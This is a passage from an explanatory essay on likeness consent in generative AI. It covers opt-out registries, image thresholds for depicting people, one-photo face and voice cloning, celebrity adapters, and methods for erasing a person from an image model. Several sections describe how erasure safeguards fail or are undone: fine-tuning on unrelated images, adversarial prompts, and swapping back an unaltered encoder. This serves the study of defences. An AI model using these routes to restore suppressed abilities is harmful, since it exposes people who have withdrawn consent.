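This seems a reasonable trade for the actor, who has a lot to protect and whose face is already public. It is less attractive to the nurse, who would give up some privacy now to guard against a fake that may never exist. If every company ran its own registry, she would have to repeat the process for each one. A shared registry would spare her that, but it would hold everyone's templates in one place.

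### Models that people have already downloaded

An opt-out registry works only where a company checks it. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile on datalicenses.pages.dev, says that Spawning's registry depends on developers choosing to honour it, and lists the public site as under maintenance. Laws could require developers to check a registry. The right to object in European data protection law already gives some refusals legal force, though how it applies to a trained model is disputed.

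Even a legal duty couldn't affect a model that the nurse's colleague runs on his own computer, and he can remove any filter that came with the software. If the developer honours her refusal in its next version, or later finds a way to remove her from the model, the copies people have already saved stay the same.

According to jmason.ie (2024), LAION, the nonprofit behind LAION-5B, said that the best protection was for people to take their photographs off the internet. Hye Jung Han, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, disagreed. Most of the people in the photographs she was concerned about had some privacy, because a reverse image search mostly could not find their pictures. They had little reason to foresee that developers would use the pictures years later. Taking the pictures down now also would not change models that have already learned from them.

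Detection on platforms does help here, because YouTube's software works regardless of which model made a video. It may find a fake made at home if the colleague posts it to YouTube, but not if he sends it to a group chat.

### How many people refuse

By March 2023 Spawning had collected refusals for about 80 million works in LAION-5B, a little over 1% of the dataset. Individuals using its website accounted for just over 40,000 of them, or about one in 2,000 (Open Future, *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks*, 2023). The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock.

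These figures count artworks, not people or faces, and the organisations may have refused on behalf of artists who had no strong opinion. But the figures suggest that refusal becomes common mainly when somebody else does the work. The same was true of Sora. TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* reports that some talent agencies sent OpenAI opt-out notices for their clients. They did so even though an anonymous Hollywood source had said there was no formal process, according to The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*. The nurse has no agent to send a notice for her. OpenAI later moved from opt-out to opt-in for celebrities, according to Tom's Guide.

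People tend to stay with whatever default they are given, because they don't notice it, because changing it takes effort, or because they assume somebody chose it for a good reason. Behavioural economists call this the default effect. It means that people who don't opt out aren't necessarily content, and that low numbers under an opt-in rule wouldn't show that most people objected.

The effort of opting out grows with the number of companies. When the British government considered letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, respondents said that doing so across many platforms and copies would be impossible for individuals and small firms, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The government shelved the plan. Developers say that they can't ask everyone for permission, but individuals can object just as fairly that they can't send a refusal to every developer.

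The choice of default depends on how many mistakes each option produces and how bad those mistakes are. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 1,000 people, 900 wouldn't mind if strangers generated pictures of them and 100 would, and that only one in ten changes a default they dislike. Opt-out would leave 90 people available against their wishes, while opt-in would leave 810 people unavailable who wouldn't have minded. Opt-in produces nine times as many mistakes, so opt-out is the better rule unless each of its mistakes is more than nine times as bad as a mistake under opt-in.

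Opt-out might well pass that test for a cartoon of the nurse as an astronaut. If the tool makes the cartoon and she minds, she is mildly annoyed, and if it wrongly refuses, her colleagues lose a joke. Opt-out almost certainly fails the test for a realistic video in which she tells her patients to stop taking their medicine. She could lose their trust or her job, while the stranger who wanted the video could have used an invented nurse.

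## Does a model's ability to depict someone come from that person's data?

Keeping the nurse's pictures out of training protects her only if a model must train on them to depict her. In that case, she can prevent the ability by refusing, and the developer has an obvious time to ask her, before training begins. Otherwise, a stranger could still generate a video of her even if she had refused every developer.

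The answer matters to all four positions. Requiring consent before training, or letting people opt out of it, makes most sense if a model's ability to depict people comes from their own pictures. If the ability comes from elsewhere, the third view is stronger, because a developer that never used the nurse's pictures has done nothing to her in particular. The "consent gap" that Pistilli and Trevelin describe would also be wider than they suggest, since it would include people whom no developer had a reason to ask.

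A model can depict someone's face only if it receives some information about it. That information can come through training, a user's request or an adapter, and a different person controls each route.

### Counting the pictures

When a user gives a model only a person's name, the information it uses to depict that person must have come from its training data. Verma and colleagues define the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training pictures of a person that a model needs to produce new, recognisable pictures of them when given their name.

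The direct way to find that number is to train a series of models that differ only in *k*. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $10 million for one person with 100,000 pictures, so they compared different people within existing models. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 art styles. Some rarely appeared in the training data, and others appeared tens of thousands of times. They used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, which were trained on the same pictures, and version 2.1, which was trained on a set about two and a half times as large.

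The researchers counted each person's pictures by searching the captions for the name and using face recognition to discard pictures of anyone else. They needed the second step because only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person or style contained that person or style. Each model made 1,000 pictures of each person, 200 for each of five prompts, and software scored how closely the generated faces matched the real ones.

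Finally, they ordered the people in each set from fewest pictures to most. The scores start near zero and later jump. They used a change-detection algorithm to find the points where the average score shifts, and took the first as the threshold. This was 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians in versions 1.1 and 1.5, and 527 and 369 in version 2.1. These figures for faces fall within the published range of 200 to 600, although some art styles needed only 112 pictures.

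The method rests on three assumptions:

- People in a set are interchangeable, so a politician with 300 pictures shows what would happen to any other politician with 300.
- Nothing else affects both the number of pictures and the likeness.
- Every picture of a person teaches the model equally well.

The third assumption is false in some cases, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. The training data included 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them and the model couldn't depict her. Politicians may have a lower threshold than celebrities because they appear alone about twice as often. The second assumption is also doubtful, since famous people probably have sharper portraits and more accurate captions in addition to more pictures.

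The threshold is therefore a rough average for a group, and someone just below it, such as a local politician with 180 pictures, can't be sure that a model won't depict them recognisably. When 15 volunteers rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their judgements of who was recognisable agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time, which is good enough to separate the nurse from the actor.

The actress Thandiwe Newton is an apparent exception, because the model could depict her although she had only 172 pictures under that name. She had another 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". If she had refused to let her pictures be used for training, a developer who searched only for "Thandiwe Newton" would have removed about 1% of them.

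### Newer models

Those versions of Stable Diffusion date from 2022, and Verma and colleagues don't claim that their numbers apply to other models. Outsiders can't repeat the count for the leading models of 2026, because their developers don't fully disclose the training data.

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) devised a test that needs only a model's outputs. They ask the model for four pictures of a named person. If it has learned that person's face, the pictures tend to show the same face; otherwise, each shows a different plausible stranger, based on whatever the name suggests about sex or ethnicity. They tried this on 1,269 public figures with Wikipedia pages, pairing each real name with an invented one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster.

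A version of the test that also compared faces across names was run on Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model. It distinguished real names from invented ones 79% of the time, and 90% of the time for the more famous half. For the least famous tenth, it did little better than guessing, presumably because the model had never learned their faces. Models also produced closer likenesses of more famous people, with correlations between fame and likeness of 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model. These results support the general pattern that Verma and colleagues found, but they give no new threshold because fame is only a stand-in for the number of pictures. The nurse could run the test on her own name, though Alper and colleagues warn against relying on it alone for any one person.

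The two tested versions of Flux, a model family released in 2024, were much worse at depicting people by name and tended to produce generic faces. Users have speculated that the developer rewrote the captions or removed names from them. If so, a model's ability to depict someone by name depends on the captions as well as the pictures, and a developer could train on the actor's photographs without enabling the model to depict him by name. He might still object to the use of his photographs, but that is different from objecting to being depictable by name.

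### What one photograph does

The nurse's dozen pictures are too few to teach a model her name, but a user needs only one of them as a reference input to depict her. The usual method relies on an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. *PIU* (Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making such models forget a person, describes how this works in a face generator called Arc2Face. A face-recognition network converts the photograph into 512 numbers that describe the face. Arc2Face inserts these numbers into a fixed prompt, in effect "photo of a … person", where a describing word would go. The numbers then guide the removal of noise just as words do in an ordinary image model.

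Other systems let the user write any prompt and take the face as a separate input. In *Beyond Facial Consistency*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the image model one set of numbers for the face and another for hair, build and clothing as it removes the noise. The leading commercial models accept photographs along with the prompt, but their developers keep the details of how this works private.

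None of this requires the nurse's pictures to have been in the training data. The face-recognition network learned from photographs of many people to produce similar numbers for pictures of the same person and dissimilar numbers for pictures of different people. It can then describe a face it has never processed. The ability to depict her therefore comes almost entirely from other people's data. Even if her pictures had been included, training without them would have produced practically the same network.

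She also cannot do much by protecting her own photographs. Some tools invisibly alter a picture in ways that disrupt image generators. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, point out that these tools work only if every picture of the person has been altered, including old ones already in circulation and any taken covertly.

### How close the likeness is

Researchers usually measure a likeness by running the real and generated faces through a face-recognition network and comparing the two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*:

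similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated faces.

Xiao and colleagues gave several models one full-body photograph of each of 100 people and asked for images of them in new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 0.85, Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 0.59, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.33. InfiniteYou, which anyone can download, scored 0.75. Ren and colleagues tested models on about 300 people and got lower scores for the two leading commercial models, 0.64 for GPT-Image-2 and 0.50 for Nano Banana 2.

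The difference probably comes partly from what each result was compared with. Xiao and colleagues used the photograph they had supplied, which favours a model that copies the photograph's expression and lighting. Ren and colleagues used an average of several photographs, which is closer to measuring whether the result looks like the person in general. Ren and colleagues also have a commercial interest in low scores for their company's competitors. In their tests, GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits, so a user who wants a series of pictures may still prefer an adapter.

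For comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.1 reached at most about 0.5 in the study by Verma and colleagues, even for people who appeared in tens of thousands of training pictures. The tests differ too much to compare the scores exactly, but the best recent models seem to get at least as close a likeness from one photograph as Stable Diffusion 1.1 got from tens of thousands.

These scores don't measure whether the nurse's patients would recognise her. Ren and colleagues showed pairs of generated pictures to people who knew the subjects, in about 1,000 comparisons involving ten volunteers, but asked only which picture they preferred. The preferred picture could still look slightly wrong to everyone who knows the subject.

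### A few seconds of speech

Voice cloning can also use an encoder, which in the Qwen3-TTS voice models turns a short recording into numbers. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes a second method, in which the user supplies the recording with its transcript and the model uses the pair as an example. This method better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

A developer can add voice cloning to a finished model. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) started with a model that made videos with speech but didn't let users control whose voice it was. They connected the encoder from Qwen3-TTS to it with one small added layer, then briefly trained the combined model on clips with reference recordings of 1.2 to 4 seconds. On software measures of similarity, its voices matched the speakers more closely than those of five other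 systems, including Qwen3-TTS, although it made more mistakes with the words.

More recorded speech seems to improve a voice clone only a little. The *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similarity score of 0.605 with one reference clip and 0.633 with three. If that holds for other systems, the actor's many hours of recorded speech make him only slightly easier to clone than a nurse who has left one voicemail.

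Both of these tests used public research recordings, which developers may also have trained on. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) gives better evidence about ordinary people because it used 220 speakers recruited online for research. The researchers cloned each voice from two short recordings with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Listeners judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that mistake with two different people who sounded alike in only about 11% of cases. Other listeners, who heard single clips, recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time.

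*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a lower success rate for voice clones of 100 public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the same speaker 59% of the time. But they accepted two real recordings of the same person, made on different occasions, only 69% of the time, and recordings of two different people 26% of the time. The rate for clones was therefore about three quarters of the way from the rate for different people to the rate for the same person.

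In most of these trials the listener couldn't name the speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people who know a voice well may be harder to fool. If so, a call in the nurse's cloned voice would be less likely to fool her sister than to fool a patient who has met her twice.

### The trade in adapters

An adapter does learn from pictures of the person depicted, but it is trained by a user, not the company that built the model. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models and adapters labeled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Users uploaded nearly 2,400 of them in December 2024 alone.

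Of about 2,000 files of real people examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" files, 46 depicted people who worked in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in pornography and 13 internet personalities. Only one of the 100 depicted an individual man. Many files had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use, though the site prohibited sexual pictures of real people.

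Those 100 files accounted for only about a tenth of the downloads. The other 34,000 or so averaged almost 400 downloads each, so demand extended well beyond the biggest stars. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" files had tags linking the person to Instagram, and some of those people were hardly celebrities. Supply was more concentrated, since about 2,800 users had uploaded all the files and one of them had uploaded 975. This suggests that a site could considerably reduce the number of files by banning a few people.

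Consent played almost no part. Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site, prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, but Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 200 adapters and models of real people there, and none of their descriptions mentioned consent. Civitai's rules placed tighter limits on the pictures users displayed on the site than on what they could make with an adapter elsewhere.

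These figures are two years old and leave out anything people shared privately. They measure downloads, not pictures or victims. Someone who wanted a picture of the nurse would have little reason to publish an adapter of her, so the public count is least informative about people like her.

Flux was poor at depicting celebrities by name, but in December 2024 adapters of real people made up 44% of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai. Flux was also better and easier to adapt than earlier models, so its weakness with names may not be the reason for that high share. Still, people who wanted a particular face could use an adapter to get it.

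### What refusing training would change

If the nurse refused to let models train on her data, she would still be almost as easy to depict. No model is likely to have learned to match her name to her face, and a colleague could depict her without that, using one photograph or a short recording. Refusing could still matter to her for other reasons, such as not wanting a company to profit from her holiday pictures.

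The actor has more to gain. If a developer found and removed nearly all his pictures, under every spelling of his name, its next model would probably respond to the name with an invented face. A user who wanted his likeness would then have to supply a film still. This takes a few seconds, but the extra step would prevent some idle requests, and the still would give a company that runs the model on its own servers a face to check before generating anything. Removing the pictures wouldn't affect adapters that people had already made of him.

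Agreeing to training has similarly limited effects. If the actor sells a developer the right to train on his films, he can charge for the use of his work, and users may then be able to generate him by typing his name. But a user with a still of him can depict him without that agreement, and his refusal of one developer doesn't bind the others. If representability itself requires consent, then consent is needed again when a user uploads a face or shares an adapter.

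If many people withheld their pictures, they might accomplish more than one person could, since encoders learn from other people's faces. The effect would depend on how many faces an encoder needs. Xiao and colleagues trained their additions on pictures of 850 people, but the networks they built on had already learned from far larger collections. If a few thousand paid volunteers were enough to train a good encoder from scratch, even a mass refusal would protect nobody from reference inputs. Researchers could test this by training encoders on increasing numbers of consenting people and measuring how well each one works on people outside its training data.

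A developer could also measure how much a person's own pictures matter in a current model. Before a training run it had already planned, it could pick several hundred people at random and remove all, half or none of their pictures. After training, it could prompt the model to depict each person, first by name and then from a photograph, and have people who know them judge the results. The results from names would give a threshold without assuming that different people are interchangeable. The results from photographs would show whether being in the training data makes someone easier to depict from a photograph, which none of these studies measured.

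## Can the ability to depict someone be removed afterwards?

Suppose an actor lets a developer train an image model on his films, then withdraws his consent two years later. The developer can stop using the films that day, but the trained model will still produce his face when a user types his name. Unless the developer can stop the model from doing this, his withdrawal is only a request that nobody use the model to depict him.

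He might want the model to become what it would have been without his films. He might only want his name to stop producing his face. Or he might want the model to be unable to depict him, whatever a user types or uploads. *Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model to behave as if it had never learned certain data or abilities. Most unlearning methods for image models are designed to break the link between a name and a face, though words like "erase" and "forget" can suggest that they do more.

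### Training again without the data

The exact method is to delete the actor's pictures from the training data and train a new model from scratch. If the developer finds every picture, the actor ends up in the same position as if he had refused training at the start. The nurse would again gain almost nothing.

Few developers could afford to retrain a model each time somebody withdrew. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) calls retraining a released model for every newly identified concept "rarely practical". A developer could more realistically collect withdrawals and leave out all the affected pictures when it trains its next model. Until then, users could still generate the actor's face by entering the actor's name.

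The developer may also have several versions to replace. Many image models now come in a fast version, a copy trained to do in two to eight steps what the original does in 50 to 100. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that unwanted content can pass from the original to the fast version and even become more frequent there. Making a new fast version from a cleaned original takes a lot of computing. The paper cites one method that needed 32 hours on a single high-end chip and another that needed 36 hours on 72 of them. Earlier unlearning methods assume many small steps and work poorly on models that take only a few, so the paper introduces a method designed for fast versions, which changes them directly in about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

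### Steering a model away from a name

An alternative that takes less computation is *concept erasure*, which is unlearning aimed at a named thing, such as one person's face, rather than at particular training examples. Newer work usually builds on two methods from 2023 and 2024.

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, trains the model a little further. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and uses it to predict the noise in the same picture twice, once with the actor's name as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two is what his name contributes. ESD then builds a target that goes the other way:

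ε* = ε₀(*z*, *t*, ∅) − λ [ε₀(*z*, *t*, *c*) − ε₀(*z*, *t*, ∅)]

Here ε₀ is the frozen model's prediction, *z* is the noisy picture, *t* is the stage of the process, *c* is the actor's name, ∅ is the empty prompt, and λ sets how strongly to push the picture away from the actor's face. The developer trains the working copy until its prediction for the actor's name matches ε*. Typing his name then moves the picture away from his face.

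Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, needs no further training. A text encoder turns each prompt into vectors, and tables of weights inside the model convert those vectors into information that guides the picture. UCE calculates a change Δ to such a table, *W*, by least squares:

minimise over Δ: ‖(*W* + Δ)*C*₁ − *WC*\*‖² + ‖Δ*C*₀‖²

The columns of *C*₁ are the vectors for the names to erase, and those of *C*\* are the vectors for their replacements. If "a man" replaces the actor's name, the first term is small when his name now has the effect that "a man" used to have. The columns of *C*₀ are the vectors for everything the developer wants to keep, and the second term is small when the change hardly affects them. A computer can solve the equation exactly in seconds.

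The two terms conflict more as the list of names grows, because the model uses many of the same components for all faces. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires Δ*C*₀ to be zero instead of just small. If each vector has *d* numbers and the things to keep occupy *r* independent directions, only *d* − *r* directions remain for Δ. For example, if *d* is 768 and *r* is 700, 68 directions remain. To free up directions, SPEED drops from the protected list anything the erasure would barely affect. It also adds slight variations of the remaining items to the list.

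### What happens to other people's faces

Li and colleagues tested SPEED by erasing 100 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 500 pictures of the erased celebrities and 500 of another 100 celebrities they wanted to keep, then ran software that recognises famous faces on the pictures. They compared SPEED with UCE and MACE, a slower method that trains small add-ons.

| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Time to erase 100 |
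|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 90.2% | 89.7% | – |
| UCE | 0.0% | 20.9% | 2 seconds |
| MACE | 4.8% | 80.2% | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% | 5 seconds |

UCE achieved its perfect score for erasure largely by breaking the model, as its pictures for everyday captions also stopped matching the captions. SPEED did far less damage, but the software still recognised about 6% of its pictures of erased people. If each picture had an independent 6% chance of being recognisable, a user who tried 20 times would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one recognisable picture. The failures may instead be concentrated on a few of the 100 celebrities, in which case the chance would be higher for them and lower for the rest.

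CARE, a method from Upman and colleagues, intervenes while the model is generating an image and leaves its weights unchanged. An earlier method of this kind subtracted whatever the target person's name contributed at certain points in the network. Part of that contribution is common to all faces, so the subtraction also altered other people. CARE compares the target with a few people it should preserve and gives less weight to what they have in common.

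When Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee from a model, the software score for how well pictures matched his name fell from 30.8 to 18.4, compared with 20.7 for the earlier method. They measured damage to pictures of other people with FID, a statistic for the difference between two sets of pictures, where zero means no difference. The FID for pictures of Tom Cruise was 5.9, compared with 13.1 under the earlier method and 71.2 under MACE. They copied the other methods' figures from a previous paper rather than rerunning the methods, so small differences may not mean much. They also found that too much protection for other faces prevents erasure altogether, with Bruce Lee's score staying near 30 at the most protective settings.

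Erasing one person from a model is most likely to accidentally erase people who resemble them or whom the model associates with them. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) removed eight celebrities one at a time and checked the effect on four related people for each, such as Joe Biden when the target was Barack Obama. Their method measures how far each part of a prompt points towards the target and removes only that much. The targets' faces before and after removal had a similarity score of 0.16, compared with 0.76 for the related people. Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo overlapped more than most pairs, so erasing one is more likely to affect the other.

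This method can also respond to prompts that avoid the name. The prompt "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that Elon Musk's name did. If the method responded only to names, a user could get around the actor's erasure by describing his best-known role.

### Models that work from a photograph

None of this helps the nurse, because prompting the model with her name never produced her face. To protect her, a developer would have to change how the model responds to her photograph.

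Cancino Estrada and colleagues tried this on the face generator Arc2Face. Their method, PIU, adapts ESD's training target. It steers the model away from the target person and towards a stand-in, because the model still produces a generic person when no face is specified. The training also penalises any change to other people's faces. They found that a stand-in with a similarity of about 0.2 to the target person worked best, because a closer one left too much of the person's likeness and a more distant one spoiled the pictures.

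Cancino Estrada and colleagues repeated the experiment for 50 people, starting each time from the original model. Before unlearning, generated faces had an average similarity of 0.78 to the person in the photograph. PIU reduced this to 0.31 for the person it was removing, while other people's similarity fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. A competing method reached 0.32 for the target but lowered other people's similarity to 0.44. UCE, a method designed for text prompts, left the target at 0.59 even after the researchers adapted it to this model. Methods for erasing names thus seem to work poorly on faces.

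A similarity of 0.31 is still well above the typical score for unrelated faces. More aggressive removal reduced it to 0.19 in a smaller test, but the pictures got worse. PIU also took its stand-ins from the real people in its dataset. Invented stand-ins would be safer, because if a company used real people, a user who asked for an obscene picture of the nurse might get one that looked like somebody else who had never agreed to anything.

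Shi and colleagues changed only the image encoder, not the generator. Their method, IREU, needs one photograph of each person. It swaps another face into the target's photograph and records which of the encoder's numbers change most. It then trains the encoder to shift those numbers whenever it processes the target and to leave other people's numbers unchanged.

The removal also worked on photographs of the same people that the encoder had not been trained on. The resulting images had a similarity of 0.15 to those photographs, whether the researchers removed one person or five. The researchers then showed 54 volunteers 12 pairs of pictures, made before and after unlearning. The volunteers thought a pair showed the same person 7% of the time after one person was removed, and 12.5% after five were. For an earlier method, the figures were 28% and 59%. A cruder version of IREU that changed all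 the encoder's numbers removed its targets equally well, but after five removals the encoder could hardly reproduce other people's faces.

Shi and colleagues then put the altered encoder into a different image generator, where it still worked without more training. A developer could therefore alter one encoder and use it in several products. But a user who runs the generator on their own computer can replace the altered encoder with the original one.

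*Speaker unlearning* applies the same idea to voices. Researchers train a speech model to produce a different voice when given a recording of a chosen person. Preferably, the substitute voice varies between requests so that it doesn't reveal whom they removed. This is harder with models that can copy a voice in more than one way. Altering the voice encoder in Qwen3-TTS, for example, would leave its other method working. A developer would also have to avoid damaging the model's ability to copy the nurse's sister, who may sound very much like her.

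### What the scores leave out

Erasure studies use several measures of success, and a method can do well on one while failing in a way that matters to the person depicted.

The score Upman and colleagues used for Bruce Lee measures how well a whole picture fits its text. It can fall because the clothes or the background changed, even if the face is still his, and it can stay high for a lookalike in a martial arts pose. FID also compares whole pictures, but in sets, so it could miss serious damage to one person's face in a large set. Software that recognises celebrities can only check for people it has learned to recognise, which excludes the nurse.

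Face similarity is closer to what matters, but it can be measured only when the software detects a face. In the tests by Shivam and colleagues, the software found no face in 21% of the pictures of erased people, against 3% for related people. The researchers also compared the new faces with the unaltered model's pictures of each celebrity, not with real photographs. For some celebrities, the unaltered model did not produce a consistent face, so a low score after erasure is weak evidence that the erasure worked.

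Another problem arises when a method uses the same software for training and testing. PIU changes how the generator responds to a face-recognition network's numbers, and its main test uses that network's numbers too. A picture might therefore pass the test even though people still recognise the person in it. Cancino Estrada and colleagues repeated the test with a different network for this reason. Human judgement is a better check, and Shi and colleagues used it. But their volunteers compared two generated pictures, and the nurse would care more about whether her patients recognised her in the second one.

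All these scores also describe the model on the day the developer changes it.

### Whether the ability comes back

People who download an image model often train it further, for example to depict their own dog. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such ordinary training brings erased things back. The researchers used seven methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion, and ran further experiments with nudity and Van Gogh's style. They then trained each altered model on four pictures of a dog, using three common techniques, and prompted it for guns again.

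Training on the dog partly undid the erasure. After ESD, 2% of the test prompts still produced a gun, and the training raised this to between 6% and 24%, depending on the technique. On adversarial prompts, which software had constructed to defeat the erasure, the rate rose from 20% to between 46% and 60%. Another method, which had started with the best scores, went from 0% to between 10% and 14% on the standard prompts, and from 10% to as much as 48% on the adversarial ones. UCE changed little on the standard prompts but reached 56% on the adversarial ones in the worst case. However, a second set of adversarial prompts became less effective against ESD after the extra training.

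The researchers' own method, SHACE, held up best. It identifies parts of the network that later training tends to leave unchanged and keeps the erasure out of them. After training on the dog, SHACE allowed guns in 2% to 6% of standard prompts and 16% to 22% of hostile ones. Without this protection, the method scored slightly better at first, but guns returned in 34% of standard prompts. A developer choosing between the two versions on their initial scores would have picked the one whose erasure held up worse.

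The reason SHACE works is less clear. Protecting 30 randomly chosen parts of the network kept the rate on standard prompts just as low, at 4%, although the random choice did much worse on hostile prompts before and after the extra training. Some of the benefit may come from limiting the edit at all, rather than from the particular parts SHACE protects.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, studied deliberate attempts to undo an erasure. They used ESD and UCE to remove ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, and five artistic styles. Before erasure, software recognised the right object in 75% of pictures. ESD reduced this to 0.5% and UCE to 11%. Brief retraining then raised it to 47% or 77% for ESD, and to 49% or 58% for UCE, depending on which of two retraining methods they used. Retraining also brought back the styles. When they timed the process for one object, it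 took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

Neither study tested faces. A person's face might be harder to restore than a gun, since a likeness has to be precise before anyone recognises it, while almost any gun is recognisable as a gun. But it might be easier, because the model keeps what it has learned about faces in general. Researchers should run the same experiments on the likenesses of people who give permission.

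### Suppression and removal

Both studies suggest that these methods mostly achieve *suppression*, blocking the usual ways of calling up an ability while leaving it in the model. The alternative explanation is that the models lost the concept and then relearned it.

That explanation is hard to rule out for one of Liu and Zhang's two kinds of retraining, which gave the model new pictures of the missing object. An adapter can teach a model a face it has never learned, so success with new pictures doesn't show that anything was left after the erasure. The other kind relied on the model's own predictions, and it restored more of what ESD had erased. The dog experiment is even stronger evidence, because four pictures of a dog contain no information about guns, so any ability to depict guns that came back must have been in the model already.

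Some newer methods leave the model's original weights unchanged instead of attempting removal. CARE and the method of Shivam and colleagues intervene only while the model is running. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attaches small add-ons that become active when the network's internal signals indicate the erased concept. Whoever runs the software can leave these additions out. Shivam and colleagues acknowledge this and intend their method for companies that run models on their own servers.

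Even if the link between the actor's name and his face were completely removed, a user could depict him by uploading a film still, so he would be about as exposed as the nurse has always been.

PIU and IREU close that gap in the treated model by making it unlearn a face. But even if the model never learned from the nurse's pictures, the developer has to train it on her photograph to make it fail for her and work for everyone else. The altered model therefore contains more information about her than the original did. Its encoder works rather like a registry of people who have refused to be depicted, and she has to supply a photograph to be added to it.

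### Copies and large numbers

None of this affects copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish an altered version and ask everyone to switch, but those who want the actor's face have the most reason to keep the old file. Fast versions and other models that people have built from the original can also still depict him, as can any adapters made for that purpose.

A company that runs its model only on its own servers can honestly promise to act if the actor withdraws consent, but one that lets people download the model can promise only to change future versions. It should say so before the actor agrees. If consent to the use of a likeness must stay revocable, as Sun argues consent over one's body must, that is a reason not to offer the model for download.

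The actor's request might also arrive with 50,000 others, and nobody has shown that unlearning works on that scale. Li and colleagues erased 100 names with SPEED. Cancino Estrada and colleagues removed only one person from each copy of their model. Shi and colleagues removed up to five, and removing five took 12 times as much training as removing one.

Methods like UCE and SPEED also face a mathematical limit. The text vectors in early versions of Stable Diffusion have 768 numbers. A table of weights that acts on these vectors can exactly satisfy at most 768 independent constraints, counting both the names to erase and the things to keep. Beyond that, the developer has to accept approximations, so some names won't be fully erased or the model will depict some other people differently. Newer models may have longer vectors, but probably not long enough for everyone who might want to withdraw.

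Methods that intervene while the model is running avoid part of this problem, because the company can load each person's settings only when they are needed. Shivam and colleagues store about 925 kilobytes per person, so a million people would take up less than a terabyte, which a company could easily afford. Finding the right settings for each request would be more difficult, especially when a prompt describes someone without naming them. Shivam and colleagues also show only examples with two people removed at the same time.

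### Filters as the practical substitute

A company that runs its own model can leave the model unchanged and check prompts, uploads and finished pictures against a list of people who have withdrawn consent, as it would with an opt-out registry. This is also suppression, but it doesn't risk distorting how the model depicts other people's faces. The company can add a name within minutes, and it can check pictures that users make from photographs, which erasing a name from the model doesn't prevent.

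Filters can also match what a person has consented to more closely than unlearning can. The actor may want to stop strangers from depicting him while a studio finishes a film with his replica. A filter can let the studio's account through and block everyone else, and if he changes his mind again, the company can delete his entry from the filter's list. If he has been removed from the model itself, the studio can't use that model to depict him either.

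They have the same weaknesses as any registry: the company needs the person's biometric data, the matching makes mistakes, and they offer no protection against a model that somebody runs at home.

For people whom a model can depict by name, a company could use both erasure and a filter. If erasure left 6% of pictures recognisable, as SPEED did, and the filter missed 4% of those, as OpenAI's checks on forbidden pictures did, about one picture in 400 would be recognisable and get past the filter. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from different models and tests, and a filter for faces might do worse than one for nudity. But a user would need far more attempts to get a recognisable picture, and a company can notice an account that keeps asking.

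### What would count as proof

Liu and Zhang propose that an erased concept is not gone if a small change to the model or the prompt can bring it back. This is a useful warning, but it is too strict as a test of whether a person has been erased. A little training can teach an image model almost any new face, so even a model that had never learned from the actor's films would fail the test.

A fairer test would compare him with people the model never learned. Suppose a developer withheld the pictures of several hundred well-known people, chosen at random, before training. After removing the actor, it would give independent testers full access to the model. They would train it further on *k* photographs of the actor, and do the same for each of the withheld people. People familiar with each face would then judge the results. Let *R*(*k*) be how often they recognise the actor, and *N*(*k*) how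 often, on average, they recognise the withheld people. If the developer has removed what the model learned about him, then

*R*(*k*) ≈ *N*(*k*) for every *k*

With *k* at zero, the testers would try the actor's name, nicknames and roles, as well as prompts designed to defeat the erasure. They would also repeat the test after training the model on something irrelevant, such as the dog. If the model needed fewer photographs to reproduce the actor's face than a withheld person's, it would have retained something about him. It would also fail if it avoided his face more consistently than chance would explain, because it could do that only by retaining some information about the face. None of the studies discussed here ran a comparison like this.

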